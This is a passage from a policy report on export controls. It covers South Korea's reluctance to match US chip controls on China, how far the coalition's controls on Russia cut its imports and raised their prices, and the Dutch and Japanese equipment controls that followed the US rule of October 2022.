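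South Korea had accepted a similar bargain within eight days in 2022, but it did not accept this one. Timing may have been part of the reason. Yoon declared martial law the day after Washington issued the rule, and parliament impeached him on 14 December, which left Seoul in a poor position to negotiate. But the crisis cannot explain why Seoul has not accepted in the two years since. In November 2026, Nam, in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*, still described controls on chipmaking equipment as something that Washington might press Seoul to introduce. The pressure would come from the MATCH Act, the bill in Congress meant to align allies' controls with those of the United States. Its draft exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned plants in China, but leaves unclear whether repairs and software updates would also be exempt.

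Allen and Goldston found that Seoul can control advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment outside the international regimes. It can also restrict sales to particular buyers, though less broadly than the United States does through the Entity List. When they wrote, South Korea had not publicly restricted sales to any Chinese AI or chip company. It had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and it controlled unlisted goods only when they might be used for weapons of mass destruction or other military purposes.

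South Korea does keep some technology from China by other means. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, reported that Seoul had used its law against leaks of industrial technology "on numerous occasions" to stop transfers that could hurt South Korean companies. Seoul could stop these transfers even if they had no connection with weapons. The government is evidently willing to restrict business with China when its own industry benefits.

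### Quiet coordination or stricter controls

Yeon wrote that South Korea supported the American aim of limiting the transfer of chip technology to countries of concern. Some analysts believed that without the US controls, China would already have overtaken South Korea in NAND. But Yeon worried about how South Korean companies would pay to stay ahead. Memory makers fund research from their sales, and China is the largest market. If Western pressure led Chinese customers to buy from domestic suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix would have less to spend on the next generation of chips. He did not think subsidies from the United States, Europe and Japan could make up the loss.

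Yeon therefore wanted Washington to consult Seoul from the start. The United States had left South Korea out of its talks with the Netherlands and Japan, although those countries' controls could stop South Korean plants in China from getting equipment. If the United States wanted those plants to leave China, he argued, the two governments should plan a gradual exit together and prepare for Chinese retaliation. He also wanted the talks kept private so that politicians in either country could not exploit them. He preferred existing US mechanisms, such as the validated end user list, to new ones.

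Washington used that list in 2023 and abandoned it two years later. This exposed a weakness in Yeon's approach, because a regulator can easily withdraw a quiet favour. But it also supports his complaint about decisions made without Seoul.

American officials want more South Korean controls because South Korean suppliers could replace American ones in China. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". In 2023, after China shut out the American memory maker Micron, American politicians and companies wanted South Korean firms not to take over its sales. Chorzempa doubted that anyone could enforce this, partly because distributors handle many of the chips.

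ITIF, another Washington think tank, argued in *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) that Seoul should selectively restrict advanced technology exports to China if it wanted to remain a trusted partner. Allen and Goldston warned that simple lists of controlled goods would not be enough, citing Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea. Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals, but Japanese companies lawfully got round the requirement by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

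The German Marshall Fund's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft* concluded that unilateral American measures had worked on Seoul. It cited joint working groups on export controls and on a long-term exit for the factories in China, and billions of dollars of South Korean investment in the United States. These are real concessions, but they do not include export controls. The lost New York project also suggests that Washington's demands can conflict, since Washington wanted the investment but refused the licences that would have helped pay for it.

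### Threat, reward and cost

For both Russia and China, Washington could restrict South Korean products under US law and offered an exemption to governments that adopted similar controls. The difference in Seoul's response must therefore come largely from something else, and the obvious candidate is economic cost. Joining the controls on Russia put little at risk once Washington had confirmed that phones, cars and appliances could still be sold there. Joining controls on China could hurt sales in South Korea's largest chip market and lead Beijing to retaliate against factories.

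Seoul may also prefer to let Washington take the blame. As long as only American law restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, South Korean officials can tell Beijing that the decision was not theirs. An exemption would give them control over the licences but also make them responsible for every refusal. That responsibility was easier to bear in March 2022 because the EU, Japan and several other governments were imposing the same controls, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine. It is impossible to separate the effect of the invasion from that of the lower cost by looking at South Korea alone.

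The Russia exemption was also a more reliable reward than the factory waivers. It had a published condition, and South Korea was still on the November 2024 version of the list. The waivers had no such condition, so they gave Seoul no reason to adopt controls, and Seoul could do little to keep them. Having lost them, it has grounds to doubt that adopting matching controls would bring lasting relief.

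New American threats have since made the bargain look worse. In early December 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed considering extra duties of up to 25 per cent on South Korean products, and President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 per cent on companies that do not build factories in the United States. Chinese state media have tried to exploit the resentment. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, James Jungbok Lee (2026) recounts how the *Global Times* urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure after the Dalian dispute became public. Lee accepts that Beijing has an interest in dividing the allies, but thinks its criticism raises a fair question about whether Washington has sufficiently considered South Korean companies' interests.

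## How well the controls on Russia held

The coalition's controls cut Russia's imports of key weapons components almost in half, but only for about five months. From August 2022, Russian buyers replaced most of the lost imports through new routes, mainly China and Hong Kong. Russia has paid more for these goods since then, and many other sanctioned products have remained scarcer than before the war. The controls seem to have failed to deny Russia the goods, but partly succeeded in making them harder and more expensive to get.

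### A shared list of priority goods

The partners restricted too many goods for companies and customs officers to watch all of them equally closely. The EU restricted 2,067 of the 4,646 product categories exported to Russia, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre's *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), a study for the French research institute CEPII. Officials from the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan therefore put the goods most important to Russian weapons on a common high priority list. The list had 38 entries in July 2023. The four partners added seven more that September, including bearings for heavy vehicles and antennas for navigation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination* (2023). In February 2024 they added computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools.

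The list now has 50 entries in six tiers, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026). Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and does not make itself. Tier 2 covers other electronics, such as parts for wireless communication and satellite navigation, that Russia may be able to make but prefers to buy from the coalition. Tier 3 covers parts with more suppliers, split into electronic goods, such as digital cameras, and mechanical ones, such as bearings. Tier 4 covers equipment for making and testing electronics in one half and CNC tools in the other.

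Each entry on the list is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify goods. This makes the list much easier to use than the US control list, whose entries depend on technical details that a freight company in Almaty or Dubai may not know. The customs code is on the shipping papers, banks can search for it, and researchers can use it to follow the goods in trade statistics.

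The codes are also crude, because a chip for a missile can have the same code as a chip for a washing machine. Exporters can also lie about them. In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, Simola (2026), an economist at the Bank of Finland, points out that about 40 per cent of the EU's pre-invasion trade with Russia is still free of sanctions, so a smuggler can declare a banned product under a permitted code. Customs officers find false declarations very hard to check. Simola suggests banning more goods, partly to make this harder to do.

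In September 2023 Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told companies in Germany how the United States used the list (*Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*). He said officials concentrated on nine codes that covered most of the American parts in Russian missiles and drones. They asked exporters to watch for foreign customers who had started buying these goods only after the invasion, or had suddenly bought many more. Axelrod's example was a beauty salon that begins to import microelectronics. Banks had filed more than 400 reports of suspicious transactions in 15 months, and officials had acted on nearly a third of them.

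Besides the G7 enforcement meetings, officials from the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) began sharing information in 2023. The five countries published joint guidance on the same warning signs, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. American, British and EU officials travelled together to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to discuss diversion, the rerouting of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer. Axelrod also raised diversion in Beijing.

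Most of this work came late. The partners agreed on what to ban within days of the invasion but took more than a year to agree on which goods to look for. American officials first drew exporters' attention to the nine codes in May 2023, about nine months after Russia's imports had recovered.

### Five months of scarcity

By September 2023 the coalition's total exports to Russia had fallen by 52.3 per cent, or $81.1 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That figure covers every kind of export, and part of the fall came from financial sanctions and companies that left Russia by choice. It excludes coalition goods that reached Russia through other countries.

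In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues worked with the KSE Institute to try to measure what reached Russia. They used records of individual Russian import transactions, which identify the producer, place of manufacture, seller and place of dispatch. They tracked goods under the 45 codes then on the priority list and a wider set of components that they considered critical to Russia's military industry.

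| Period | Priority goods, monthly average | Wider set of critical components, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Imports of priority goods in 2023 were only 10 per cent below their earlier level, while imports of the wider set were still 29 per cent below. Bilousova and colleagues put the total for priority goods in those ten months at $8.77 billion. This does not quite match their monthly average, since it works out to $877 million a month, a fall of about 16 per cent.

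The choice of baseline matters more than this discrepancy. Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion of priority goods a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the pre-war average drops to about $0.89 billion a month, so Russia spent about as much on these goods in 2023 as it had in normal times. But its arms factories needed far more of them in wartime, so imports would probably have risen well above the old level if the coalition had done nothing.

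The transaction records also show why customs officers in coalition countries could do little. Companies headquartered in the coalition were responsible for at least 43.9 per cent of the priority goods Russia imported in 2023, including chips from Intel, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments. But factories in coalition countries made only 20.9 per cent of the goods, and only 4.8 per cent were shipped to Russia from a coalition country. A typical chip might be designed by an American company, made in Malaysia and sold by a company in Hong Kong, without ever passing through American or European customs.

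Bilousova and colleagues wanted producers to take more responsibility for their first sale to a distributor, because goods become harder to trace with every resale. They urged governments to investigate companies and impose large fines. They also found that the United States had sanctioned several of Russia's biggest importers of priority goods that the EU and the United Kingdom had not.

### The routes around the controls

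Russian buyers replaced Western supplies by buying the same goods through middlemen or by switching to other brands. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) used trademarks in Russian customs records up to December 2023 to tell the two apart. Direct exports to Russia under Western trademarks fell by about 70 per cent. For dual-use and industrial goods, trade through middlemen in countries without sanctions replaced about a fifth of the loss, and brands from those countries replaced another 23 to 40 per cent. Roughly half was therefore not replaced.

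Middlemen quickly found new supply routes. Almost a quarter of Russia's imports of sanctioned Western brands involved a combination of product, trademark and exporting country not previously seen in the data. Some Western companies went further than the law required and left Russia altogether. Imports of their products fell more than imports of products from companies that stayed, but middlemen also handled a larger share of what remained.

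These records leave out most trade within the Eurasian Economic Union, the customs union that Russia shares with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) fills part of this gap by comparing what European countries reported sending to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with what those three countries reported receiving. About half of the additional exports from the EU and the United Kingdom never arrived. They were declared as passing through Russia and presumably stayed there. This diversion and open resale from the three countries together offset less than 10 per cent of the sanctions' overall impact, but more than half for many individual products.

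Central Asia and the Caucasus have attracted more attention than their share of the trade justifies. They matter most for particular goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Sweden, Latvia and the United States sent much more network equipment to members of the customs union after the invasion, but found little evidence of large-scale diversion through the union for priority goods in general. In 2023 sellers in mainland China accounted for 38 per cent of Russia's priority imports and those in Hong Kong for 30.9 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for sellers in Turkey and 3.3 per cent for those in the United Arab Emirates.

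American threats closed some routes almost at once. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and in July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly sent India's banking association a thinly veiled warning. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) recounts that India's sales to Russia of goods from the electronic half of tier 3, previously at most about $10 million a month, reached $137 million that August. By September they were down to $7 million. Malaysia's sales of mechanical parts also peaked in August, at $20 million, and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025.

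### Volume

Estimates of how much Russia lost range from very little to more than half, mainly because researchers have counted different goods in different data. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) covers all the products that Western countries had banned, which had made up 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. It compares changes in sanctioned and unsanctioned trade, so that a general slump in Russian imports does not count as an effect of sanctions. Imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent. Total imports of those products, including substitutes and rerouted goods, were down by 27 per cent through 2023.

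Emlinger and Lefebvre instead looked at whether other countries had made up the loss in each product category between 2021 and 2023. They found full replacement for 37 per cent of sanctioned products but 73 per cent of those on the common high priority list. This count gives a rarely traded product the same weight as a major one. But the KSE figures for 2023 also show that priority goods recovered further than the wider set, evidently because Russia tried hardest to replace what its weapons makers needed most.

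Both 2026 editions of the KSE tracker found that the value of Russia's imports of priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period, which looks much better for the coalition than earlier figures. This does not show that the controls became five times as effective after 2023, because comprehensive Russian customs records are no longer available and the researchers had to rely on what other countries reported selling to Russia. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses trade, especially from China and Hong Kong. The United Arab Emirates report no such data, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Governments also have a reason to hide sales that might bring American sanctions.

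China's customs figures suggest a modest decline in its exports of priority goods to Russia. These exports totalled $1.9 billion in the first half of 2025, about 7 per cent less than a year earlier, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. OSW's analysis of the figures, *China-Russia trade in early 2025* (Kalwasiński, 2025), describes China as still central to Russia's war effort. The decline may not have lasted, since China's exports of all goods to Russia grew by more than 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly* (2026).

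Russia's parallel imports, branded goods that traders bring in without the trademark holder's consent, fell by 45 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025, according to official Russian figures. This is weak evidence that the controls worked, because Russia had itself removed cosmetics and perfumes from the parallel import scheme, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

### Price

Researchers agree that Russia pays more for controlled goods, though the size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison. A Bank of Finland study found that Chinese exporters raised the prices of these goods by an average of 87 per cent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, but by 9 per cent for other customers (as reported in The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported from the same research that Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25 to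 55 per cent compared with Turkey's other exports.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority goods from countries without sanctions, before and after the invasion | 122 per cent dearer |
| Simola | China's prices to Russia for sanctioned goods, compared with its other products | Rose 40 to 60 per cent more |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands compared with other brands of the same product | Rose about 25 percentage points more |
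| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Priority goods from China in 2025: Russia's price compared with that of China's other customers | About 300 per cent higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Priority goods from all suppliers: Russia's price compared with the world price | Less than 50 per cent higher for most of the war |

The last two results differ, even though China supplies about three-quarters of the goods, because China charges its other customers less than the average world price. Suppose China charges Russia $4 for a part that it sells to other customers for $1, while the average world price is $3. Russia then pays a premium of 300 per cent by the first measure and 33 per cent by the second. Some of the premium may reflect Russian orders for better or more expensive models. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the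 controls caused all of the later increase. They add that Russia's overall premium appears to have shrunk in recent months.

Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to suppliers raising their profit margins after Western competitors left. For priority goods, their estimates suggest that transport and insurance mattered at least as much as margins. Exporters of these goods in countries that had not imposed sanctions raised their prices by about 45 per cent, and the ratio of the price on arrival in Russia to the exporter's price rose by 53 per cent. Compounded, the two increases raised the price on arrival by 122 per cent.

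These increases overstate how much less Russia could buy for the same money, because they compare the same product from the same country over time, and Russia was moving to countries whose goods had been cheaper to begin with. The average price of all its imports rose by only 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022.

### Quality

That shift to cheaper suppliers is also the main statistical evidence that quality fell. In 2021 Russia paid 78 per cent more for imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions than for the same types of product from elsewhere, and Emlinger and Lefebvre infer from this that the replacements were worse. Part of the price difference may have reflected brands or higher Western wages rather than quality. But in surveys that Simola cites, Russian companies also often said that substitutes from countries without sanctions, particularly China,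 were of lower quality.

It is less clear that Russia's weapons got worse. In February 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that Russia was paying more for technology below "the elite level it wants". Axelrod said that contraband chips and lower-quality imports had made Russian weapons less effective. But Ukrainian experts who took apart captured weapons told the KSE researchers that they saw no clear sign of Russian or Chinese parts replacing advanced Western ones. Of nearly 2,800 foreign components that Ukraine had documented by early 2024, 95 per cent came from coalition companies and 4 per cent from Chinese ones. Weapons makers probably got the smuggled Western chips first, while civilian factories used substitutes.

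### The limits set by China's absence

Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the priority goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023. Even if every coalition company had kept all its products out of Russia, about half of the trade would have remained. The US government also could not count on the Chinese authorities to help enforce its rule on foreign-made goods.

China has also made it harder to control Western products. About a quarter of Russia's priority imports in 2023 were made outside the coalition for coalition companies, roughly two-thirds of them in China. China buys so many priority goods from the coalition for its own industry that researchers cannot detect resale to Russia in the totals.

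China's ability to replace the coalition varied by product. By 2025 China supplied 95 per cent of Russia's reported imports of static converters, a type of power-supply equipment, which Russia had previously bought in equal amounts from China and the coalition. China also took over the supply of CNC tools, the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown since the controls began. Russia had bought most of these machines from coalition countries, and by 2025 it was paying China a premium of nearly 300 per cent for them.

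Risinger and colleagues conclude that Russia could not replace Western chips with Chinese ones, though it could still get some Western chips. Before the war, Russia bought most of its tier 1 goods from the Netherlands, and Dutch sales jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Hong Kong is now the largest supplier, but its reported sales barely match the Dutch sales alone, and some of the chips are probably Western products sold at a markup. China's absence from the coalition therefore weakened the controls most in machine tools and ordinary electronics, while in advanced chips the larger problem was the coalition's weak control over its own companies' products.

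### Denial or cost

Critics of the controls can point to Russia's missile production, which rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month by the end of 2023, by the Ukrainian government's estimates. In July 2026 Risinger and Hilgenstock noted that Ukrainian authorities still regularly found controlled Western components in Russian weapons. Axelrod had described the coalition's aim as denying Russia the supplies and spare parts it needed to replace its battlefield losses. By that standard, the controls had failed by the end of 2023.

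Emlinger and Lefebvre think the controls should aim to make goods more expensive and harder for Russia to get, and the controls have done that. They think sanctions by only some countries cannot reasonably be expected to stop a country from importing, except for a few very sensitive products. The costs to the coalition have also been modest, at least in France. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, finds that the export bans hit a few French industries and companies hard but did little damage overall.

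However, higher prices alone could hardly have stopped the war, because the extra cost was small enough for a government at war to pay. At the 2023 rate, Russia spent about $10.5 billion a year on priority goods, or roughly 0.6 per cent of its pre-war economic output. Even if the controls had doubled the price of everything on the list, the extra cost would have been half of that spending, or about 0.3 per cent of output.

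The damage to Russian companies is stronger evidence of success. Egorov and colleagues matched customs records with company accounts, railway shipments and government contracts. Companies that had depended on imports later sanctioned produced 14 per cent less through 2023, and their competitors did not make up the difference. Companies in the military supply chain suffered similar losses. The effect also spread to the affected companies' customers and suppliers. Missile production could still rise because the state could direct scarce parts to its priority factories, but these losses suggest that Russia would have produced more without the controls. Simola seems right that the sanctions have hurt Russia, but not enough to halt the war.

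### The coalition in 2025 and 2026

The EU has continued to add sanctions. Its twentieth package, of 23 April 2026, targeted energy revenues, the arms industry, trade and financial services (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, 2026). It also included measures against Kyrgyzstan to prevent circumvention (bne IntelliNews, *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting*). Evidence gathered by American, EU and British officials had already led to sanctions on several Kyrgyz banks in 2025. In July 2026 the EU agreed on a twenty-first package, with new restrictions on oil, gas and finance. At Greece's request, it also postponed a ban on transferring Russian liquefied gas between ships for delivery to other countries (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy).

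The United States has mostly left its export controls unchanged. Exporters still needed a licence to send Russia anything on the Commerce Control List, as well as more than 2,600 kinds of industrial and commercial goods and over 600 luxury goods, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State Of US Export Controls* (2025). The law firm listed only two key changes between January and early December 2025, and neither added products to the controls on Russia. Washington did impose new sanctions that year on the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil.

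One of the two changes would have made diversion harder. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List to any business in which they held at least a 50% stake, which would have stopped them from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It suspended the rule six weeks later, on 10 November, until 9 November 2026.

The other change was a concession to Belarus. On 12 September 2025 BIS removed eight aircraft of the state airline Belavia from a list of planes that had flown in breach of US controls. Companies could then service the planes and supply them with ordinary parts, and the planes could fly to many countries, though not to Russia. BIS kept one Belavia aircraft on the list and said it would guard against diversion when considering further applications. The relief was narrow, but the permitted parts include the less advanced goods that Washington had persuaded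 its partners to control in 2022.

It is less certain how closely the partners still work together. The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan met in Washington in September 2023, in Tokyo in February 2024 and in Brussels on 10 July 2024. After the Brussels meeting, they promised to keep adjusting their rules in response to battlefield evidence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement on export controls and restrictions against Russia* (2024). It is unclear whether the four have continued to meet. They still shared the common high priority list in July 2026, but Russia's suppliers and routes had changed a good deal since the partners drew it up.

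## The chip controls on China and the partial Dutch and Japanese match

On 7 October 2022, less than eight months after the coalition against Russia formed, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without any ally's agreement. Japan's controls on equipment took effect 289 days after the American rule, and the Dutch ones after 329 days. Both governments have since added machines to their control lists. But by the end of 2025 neither had adopted the American restrictions on named Chinese chip companies, on general supplies for advanced chip factories, or on the engineers who service machines in China.

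### What Washington restricted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the aim in a speech that September. According to SWP, he wanted the United States to have "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. He also thought the controls on Russia had shown that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for Washington and its allies.

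The rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted chips, equipment and people. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its citizens. China was also merging civilian and military research, which made it hard for exporters to tell how a buyer would use a product.

Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or computers containing them. Three versions of the foreign direct product rule extended this part of the controls to goods made abroad:

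- One covered the chips and computers themselves.
- One covered goods for supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second, or 200 quadrillion at lower precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.
- One covered goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

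None of the three exempted countries that adopted similar controls.

BIS added a new entry for equipment to the control list. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. Advanced logic chips were those at 16 nanometres or below, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by Allen and Goldston. A similar requirement covered supplies for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment.

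The restrictions on people applied to "US persons", which include American companies. They needed a licence to ship anything to an advanced Chinese chip factory or service machines there, even if the machines were foreign and US export law did not otherwise cover them. BIS had previously used this power to restrict support for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. It now declared that work on advanced chips in China could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction, which CSIS calls a novel judgement.

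BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications but promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. It expected about 1,700 extra applications a year, including 1,600 for chips and computers and 50 for the newly listed equipment.

The equipment controls took effect immediately, the restrictions on US persons on 12 October, and most of the chip controls on 21 October. BIS considered the matter too urgent to let companies comment in advance. Until April 2023, it allowed most foreign companies to keep assembling and testing the restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere.

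The limits on chips soon proved too loose, because they let Nvidia, the American chip designer, sell Chinese customers slightly slower versions that BIS found nearly as good for training AI. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to many more chips and more types of equipment. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of the slower chips, the H800, which was legal to export to China until that change.

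### Why the equipment controls needed partners

The foreign direct product rule gave Washington considerable power over foreign-made chips, but less over the machines that make them. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that used few American parts and no American staff could still sell to a factory that its American competitors could not supply. According to CSIS, one US official told Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

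BIS described its new licence requirements as "unilateral" and promised to replace them with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted the same controls. This was unlikely because Russia had a veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances.

In late 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's most advanced equipment to China, according to SWP. The main question in 2022 was whether the Dutch would also restrict DUV lithography machines, which are one generation older, and whether Japan would restrict the many other machines that a chip factory needs. Washington had also proposed a "Chip 4" group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but the group was mainly about supply chains and left out the Netherlands.

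### The understanding of January 2023

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached a deal with the United States to adopt at least some controls on chipmaking equipment similar to the US ones. The three governments published no text, so analysts have inferred the deal's terms from testimony, official hints and the rules that followed.

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who supported advanced chipmaking in China. In the testimony, quoted by CSIS, he said it would also include no list of forbidden buyers like the Entity List and no specific controls on supplies for China's own equipment makers. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore keep selling products and services to China that American companies could not. Neither government had published its rules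 when he testified, and the rules they later published included none of the three measures.

The wording of the national lists also suggests close coordination, because they share technical limits that two ministries working separately would be unlikely to choose. Both governments used the same formula for the resolution of lithography machines and the same 45-nanometre limit. Both covered machines that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide with an insulating material whose dielectric constant is below 3.3.

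Japanese and Dutch officials came close to acknowledging the coordination but did not mention a deal. Japan's trade ministry, METI, proposed its list after exchanging views with allies and like-minded countries and gaining their understanding, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that specialises in export controls. The Dutch government referred to the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies when explaining its own rule.

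The three governments had good reasons for discretion. The founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement rules out controls aimed at any one state, and Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, had warned that China "won't just swallow this". SWP thought Beijing might retaliate against smaller countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, even though it had hardly done so against the United States. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which of the later gaps the three governments had agreed to and which arose because a partner failed to do its part.

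### The Dutch list

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, announced the controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. The government published them on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Schreinemacher said the reason was national security.

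The order is in the Dutch government gazette, as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It required a licence to export these machines and materials from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU:

- certain lithography machines;
- three kinds of machine that deposit thin layers of material on a wafer;
- pellicles (protective films for the patterns used in EUV lithography) and the equipment to make them.

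It also covered parts and accessories specially designed for these machines, and the software and know-how needed to develop, make or use them.

A DUV machine needed a licence only if it met two conditions. The first was a resolution, meaning the smallest feature the machine can print, of 45 nanometres or less. The order calculates resolution by multiplying the wavelength of the light by 0.25 and dividing by the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The most advanced DUV machines use 193-nanometre light, and a lens in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so the best possible resolution in air is about 48 nanometres. Reaching 45 takes an aperture of about 1.07, which requires a liquid between the lens and the wafer. Only immersion DUV machines, which use water there, could therefore meet the condition.

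The second condition concerned overlay, or how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one it printed earlier. The order covered only machines with an overlay error of at most 1.50 nanometres. Older immersion machines with larger errors stayed outside Dutch control, although the government later accepted that they too could help make advanced chips for military use.

The Netherlands closed most of this gap a year later. From 7 September 2024 it required licences for immersion machines with an overlay error of up to 2.40 nanometres, under Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024). The 2023 order had given companies nine weeks' notice, but this one took effect the day after publication. The government said the short notice was meant to spare the industry significant disadvantages. It also left Chinese buyers almost no time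 to stock up.

Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) extended the Dutch controls again from 1 April 2025. It added more deposition and cleaning machines, tools that detect defects of 21 nanometres or less, tools that measure overlay, and software that optimises patterns for DUV lithography. It also covered equipment that lets a listed DUV machine process at least 1 per cent more wafers an hour. A Chinese factory therefore needed the Dutch government's approval to increase the output of its installed machines with Dutch upgrades.

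Part of the Dutch list later became EU law. In September 2025 the European Commission added the first group of lithography machines, the original deposition machines and EUV pellicles to the EU's common control list, effective 15 November. Exporters in all 27 member states now need a licence for them. This makes the original controls more durable, because a future Dutch government could not repeal them by itself. According to Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025), the older immersion machines, the upgrades and most of the other 2025 additions remained under Dutch law alone.

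The Dutch government expected few applications. Under the original order, it estimated 24 at first and 20 a year after that. For the older immersion machines, it estimated nine at first and five a year after that. But a single lithography machine can matter a great deal to a factory, so these numbers are a poor measure of the controls' effect.

### The Japanese list

Japan published a draft ordinance on 31 March 2023, invited public comments for a month, and issued the final version on 23 May, which took effect on 23 July. It added 23 items, which METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) groups by stage of production: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching (the removal of unwanted material), one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The additions raised the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment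 from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023).

Japan's first list was longer than the Dutch one because its companies make a wider range of machines. Japan's draft was also stricter on DUV lithography. It used the same resolution limit as the Dutch order but had no overlay limit, so it also covered the older immersion machines. The Dutch order's omission of those machines mattered more in practice because ASML dominates the market.

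CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that the Japanese ordinance applies to every destination, although much of the press coverage described China as the target. But exporters need individual approval for China, while they can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Nakagawa and colleagues add that a company could apply for a bulk licence covering repeated sales to a regular Chinese customer.

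The strictness of the controls therefore depends on METI's decisions. In July 2023 Reuters reported that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Chen's *Japan semiconductor equipment export control* expected Japan to concentrate on lithography and deposition equipment for advanced chips, even though the list covered most stages of production. According to Shilov's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China*, a senior ministry official told *Nikkei* that the controlled items did not have large markets and that the effect on companies would be limited.

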